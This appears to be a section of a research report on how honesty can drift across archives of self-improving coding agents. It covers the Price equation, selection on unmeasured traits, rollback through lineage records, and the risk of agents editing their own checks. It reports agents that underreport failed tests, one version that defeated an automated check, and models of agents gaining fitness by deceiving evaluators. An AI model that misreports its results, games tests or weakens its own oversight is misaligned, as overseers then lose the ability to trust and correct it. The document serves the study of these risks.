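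Testing each of the 42 agents once is enough to compare every pair, but the results are noisy. An agent that reports 80% of failed tests will score between 72% and 88% in most samples of 100 cases. Even if all 42 agents were identical, the highest and lowest scores would typically be about 17 points apart, and applying a statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate to every pair would flag about 43 pairs as different. Researchers should therefore retest the agents with the highest and lowest scores on new cases before concluding that the branches have diverged.

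Noise also makes it hard to catch slow drift one edit at a time. With 100 cases per agent, the difference between two measured rates near 80% has a standard error of nearly six points, far more than the two-point change in the example. Measuring each agent on 3,200 cases would reduce the standard error to one point. Comparing a later version with the first agent takes far fewer cases. If ten edits each lower the rate by two points, 100 cases per agent will usually be enough to detect the total drop of 20 points.

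A fixed reference point also limits how far versions can differ from each other. Suppose the outer loop lets a version become a parent only if its rate is within 0.05 of the first agent's. The rates of any two eligible versions then differ by at most 0.10, however many edits separate them. *Evolution Under Fire* used the same idea in its floor on usefulness. This limit holds for true rates, so a real rule would need a margin for measurement error.

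### How an average can fall when no version changes

The archive's average can move even if every child behaves exactly like its parent. The following illustration has invented numbers:

| Parent | Reports a failed test | Children | Rate of each child |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 |

The three parents average 0.73. The six children average 3.7 / 6, or 0.62. No edit made any agent less honest. The average fell because the least honest parent had the most children.

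The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price developed around 1970, separates this effect from changes that happen between parent and child. Let z be a parent's rate, w its number of children, w̄ the average number of children, and Δz the average difference between its children's rates and its own. Then

```
change in average = Cov(w, z) / w̄   +   E(w × Δz) / w̄
                      selection           transmission
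```

Cov(w, z) is the covariance, which is negative if parents with lower rates tend to have more children. E is the average over all the parents. In the example, the parents have two children each on average, so

```
Cov(w, z)    = average of (w × z) − w̄ × average of z
             = 3.7/3 − 2 × 2.2/3
             = −0.233

selection    = −0.233 / 2 = −0.117
transmission = 0
```

The whole fall of about 0.12 comes from selection. If each child's rate were instead 0.05 higher than its parent's, the transmission term would be +0.05 and all six lineages would have become more honest, but the average would still fall, to 0.67.

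| Quantity | Children copy their parents | Each child's rate is 0.05 higher |
|---|---|---|
| Drift along each lineage | 0 | +0.05 |
| Spread between the highest and lowest branch | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average among parents | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Average among children | 0.62 | 0.67 |

An archive also keeps the parents. With exact copies, the average over all nine stored agents is 0.66, which understates the shift among the new versions because it includes the older ones. Looking at the new versions separately, or weighting each version by its chance of becoming the next parent, shows more clearly where the search is heading.

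In an unbranched line, each parent has one child per generation, so the covariance is zero and the entire change comes from transmission. The selection term is therefore one measurable difference between a population of successors and a single agent that changes over time.

*The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) describes the equation as a tautology, meaning that it holds for any set of parents and children by definition. The equation can show that parent C's four children lowered the average, but not why C had four. C's dishonesty might have raised its score, C might have been a better coder for unrelated reasons, or its tests might have gone well by luck. Telling these apart would take an experiment, such as changing only C's reporting habit and running the benchmark again. The calculation also needs a rule for assigning children to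 parents, and Group-Evolving Agents and the Mendel Gödel Machine use different rules when a child draws on two branches.

### Traits that nobody measures

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) likens selecting candidate agents by their test results to differences in reproduction among animals. In both cases, selection for one trait can change others that happen to go with it. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) studied this effect in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making rewarded answers more likely. They treat a model's possible answers as the population, and each training step gives some answers a larger share.

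In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the reward depended only on an answer's hidden quality. Some answers had a trait correlated with quality. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative.

Soubki and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included another person's suggested answer, and the training rewarded only correct answers. On a separate set of questions with false suggestions, the Price equation closely tracked changes in how often the model followed the suggestion. They conclude that people should monitor traits outside the reward throughout training.

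Their experiments don't show how fast a trait would spread through an archive, because they changed a model's weights and the archive systems don't. Their transmission term was also zero, because a given answer stays the same from one training step to the next. In an archive, edits can change a trait directly while selection changes how many versions have it.

*A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) studies an arrangement more like an archive, in which AIs design their own successors and the possible designs form a tree. People control only how much computing power goes to each design's descendants. Harris calls this allocation fitness and shows that it need not rise over time. An AI's long-term success depends instead on its "lineage exponent", the geometric mean, across generations, of its descendants' average fitness.

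For example, suppose one lineage's average fitness alternates between 4 and 1 each generation, while another's stays at 2.5. Both have an ordinary average of 2.5, but over two generations the first grows by a factor of 4 × 1 = 4 and the second by 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25. A trait can therefore become common because later descendants of the AIs that have it do well, even if those AIs had no early advantage.

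Harris then supposes that deceiving human evaluators adds to an AI's fitness on top of its real ability, so evolution favours both ability and deception. Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. That would help against persuasion, but it is not enough if agents can defeat the test, as version 114 did with an automated check. Harris's model leaves out communication between AIs, so it does not cover systems whose branches learn from each other.

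Measuring more traits can still miss a problem that nobody has thought to test for. Versions can also be in conflict even when their test results are identical. If two versions each had the goal of becoming the next parent, every test of their dispositions might show no difference between them, yet they would be rivals. Salib makes this point about exact copies whose goals refer to themselves. There is no evidence that versions in these archives have such goals.

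### Lineage records and rollback

An archive lets people go back and test earlier agents for neglected traits, which they can't do with a linear system that overwrites its old versions. If someone invents a better honesty test a month after a run, they can give it to the first agent, the best agent and every version in between, provided the foundation model is still available.

Zhang and colleagues count this record among the Darwin Gödel Machine's safeguards, along with isolated test environments, time limits and human monitoring. They kept the code changes and evaluations for the whole archive so that people could review them later and return to an earlier version. Only six edits separate the first agent from the best one in the SWE-bench run, so a reviewer could read each edit and test all seven versions. If the rate of honest reporting fell sharply between two consecutive versions, the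 reviewer could look first at the edit between them.

On a longer lineage, a reviewer can use binary search. If the first and last of 65 versions differ because of a single edit, testing the middle version shows which half contains that edit, and repeating this on the remaining half finds it among the 64 edits in six tests. The method works poorly for gradual drift, because no single edit caused the change.

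If the reviewer finds that the third of six edits in a lineage caused the problem, the last good version is the one just before that edit. Returning to it also discards the last three edits, unless someone can reapply them without the third. Some may not work without it, since later code often depends on earlier changes.

The outer loop would also have to stop choosing parents from the bad edit's clade, because side branches that the reviewer did not examine may have the same fault. Tallam's reversion experiment suggests that even this may not be enough when versions share logs or memories. Reviewers would then need a record of which logs each version read, as well as whose code it inherited.

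Instead of rolling back, developers can continue from the faulty version with better tests and hope that selection removes the problem. Roesner and Kohno (2026) found in *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* that a bad habit acquired early often outlasted later selection on clean tests. Later success on the benchmark is therefore not a good reason to skip a rollback.

Evidence of successful repair across successor systems is also still limited, according to a survey cited in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A thorough test of whether a repair lasts would be to restore a good version, resume the search, and check whether the fault returns several generations later. An archive makes this fairly easy because several independent searches can start from the same stored version.

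### Edits to the checks

Records and tests are useful only if they remain trustworthy. Pu and colleagues warn that if a system can modify its own procedures for auditing or rollback, later revisions may weaken human oversight. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps these procedures outside the code that agents are supposed to edit, while SICA's overseer was part of the agent's own codebase.

An edited check can hide drift without anyone intending it. Suppose version 10 passes 80% of an honesty test, someone or something then revises the test, and version 20 passes 80% of the revised one:

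| | Old test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| Version 10 | 80% | 95% |
| Version 20 | 60% | 80% |

The official record contains only the top left and bottom right figures, so honesty seems unchanged. Running both versions on both tests shows that version 20 does worse on each (the numbers are again invented). A useful archive therefore stores every version of the tests as well as every version of the agent.

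If an edit changes how a system makes successors, comparing two versions may not be enough, because the effect may appear only in their descendants. Pu and colleagues recommend paired continuations, in which two searches start from the same version with equal budgets, one using the old improvement procedure and the other using the revised one. Researchers can then compare the descendants' values as well as their skills. According to the survey, studies of reused improvement procedures have focused more on gains in capability than on whether constraints survive and people can still intervene.

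Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a design in which one part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest, and agents cannot modify that part. Agents could still learn to pass its tests without behaving as intended. People would still have to improve the tests from time to time and retest the stored versions after each revision.
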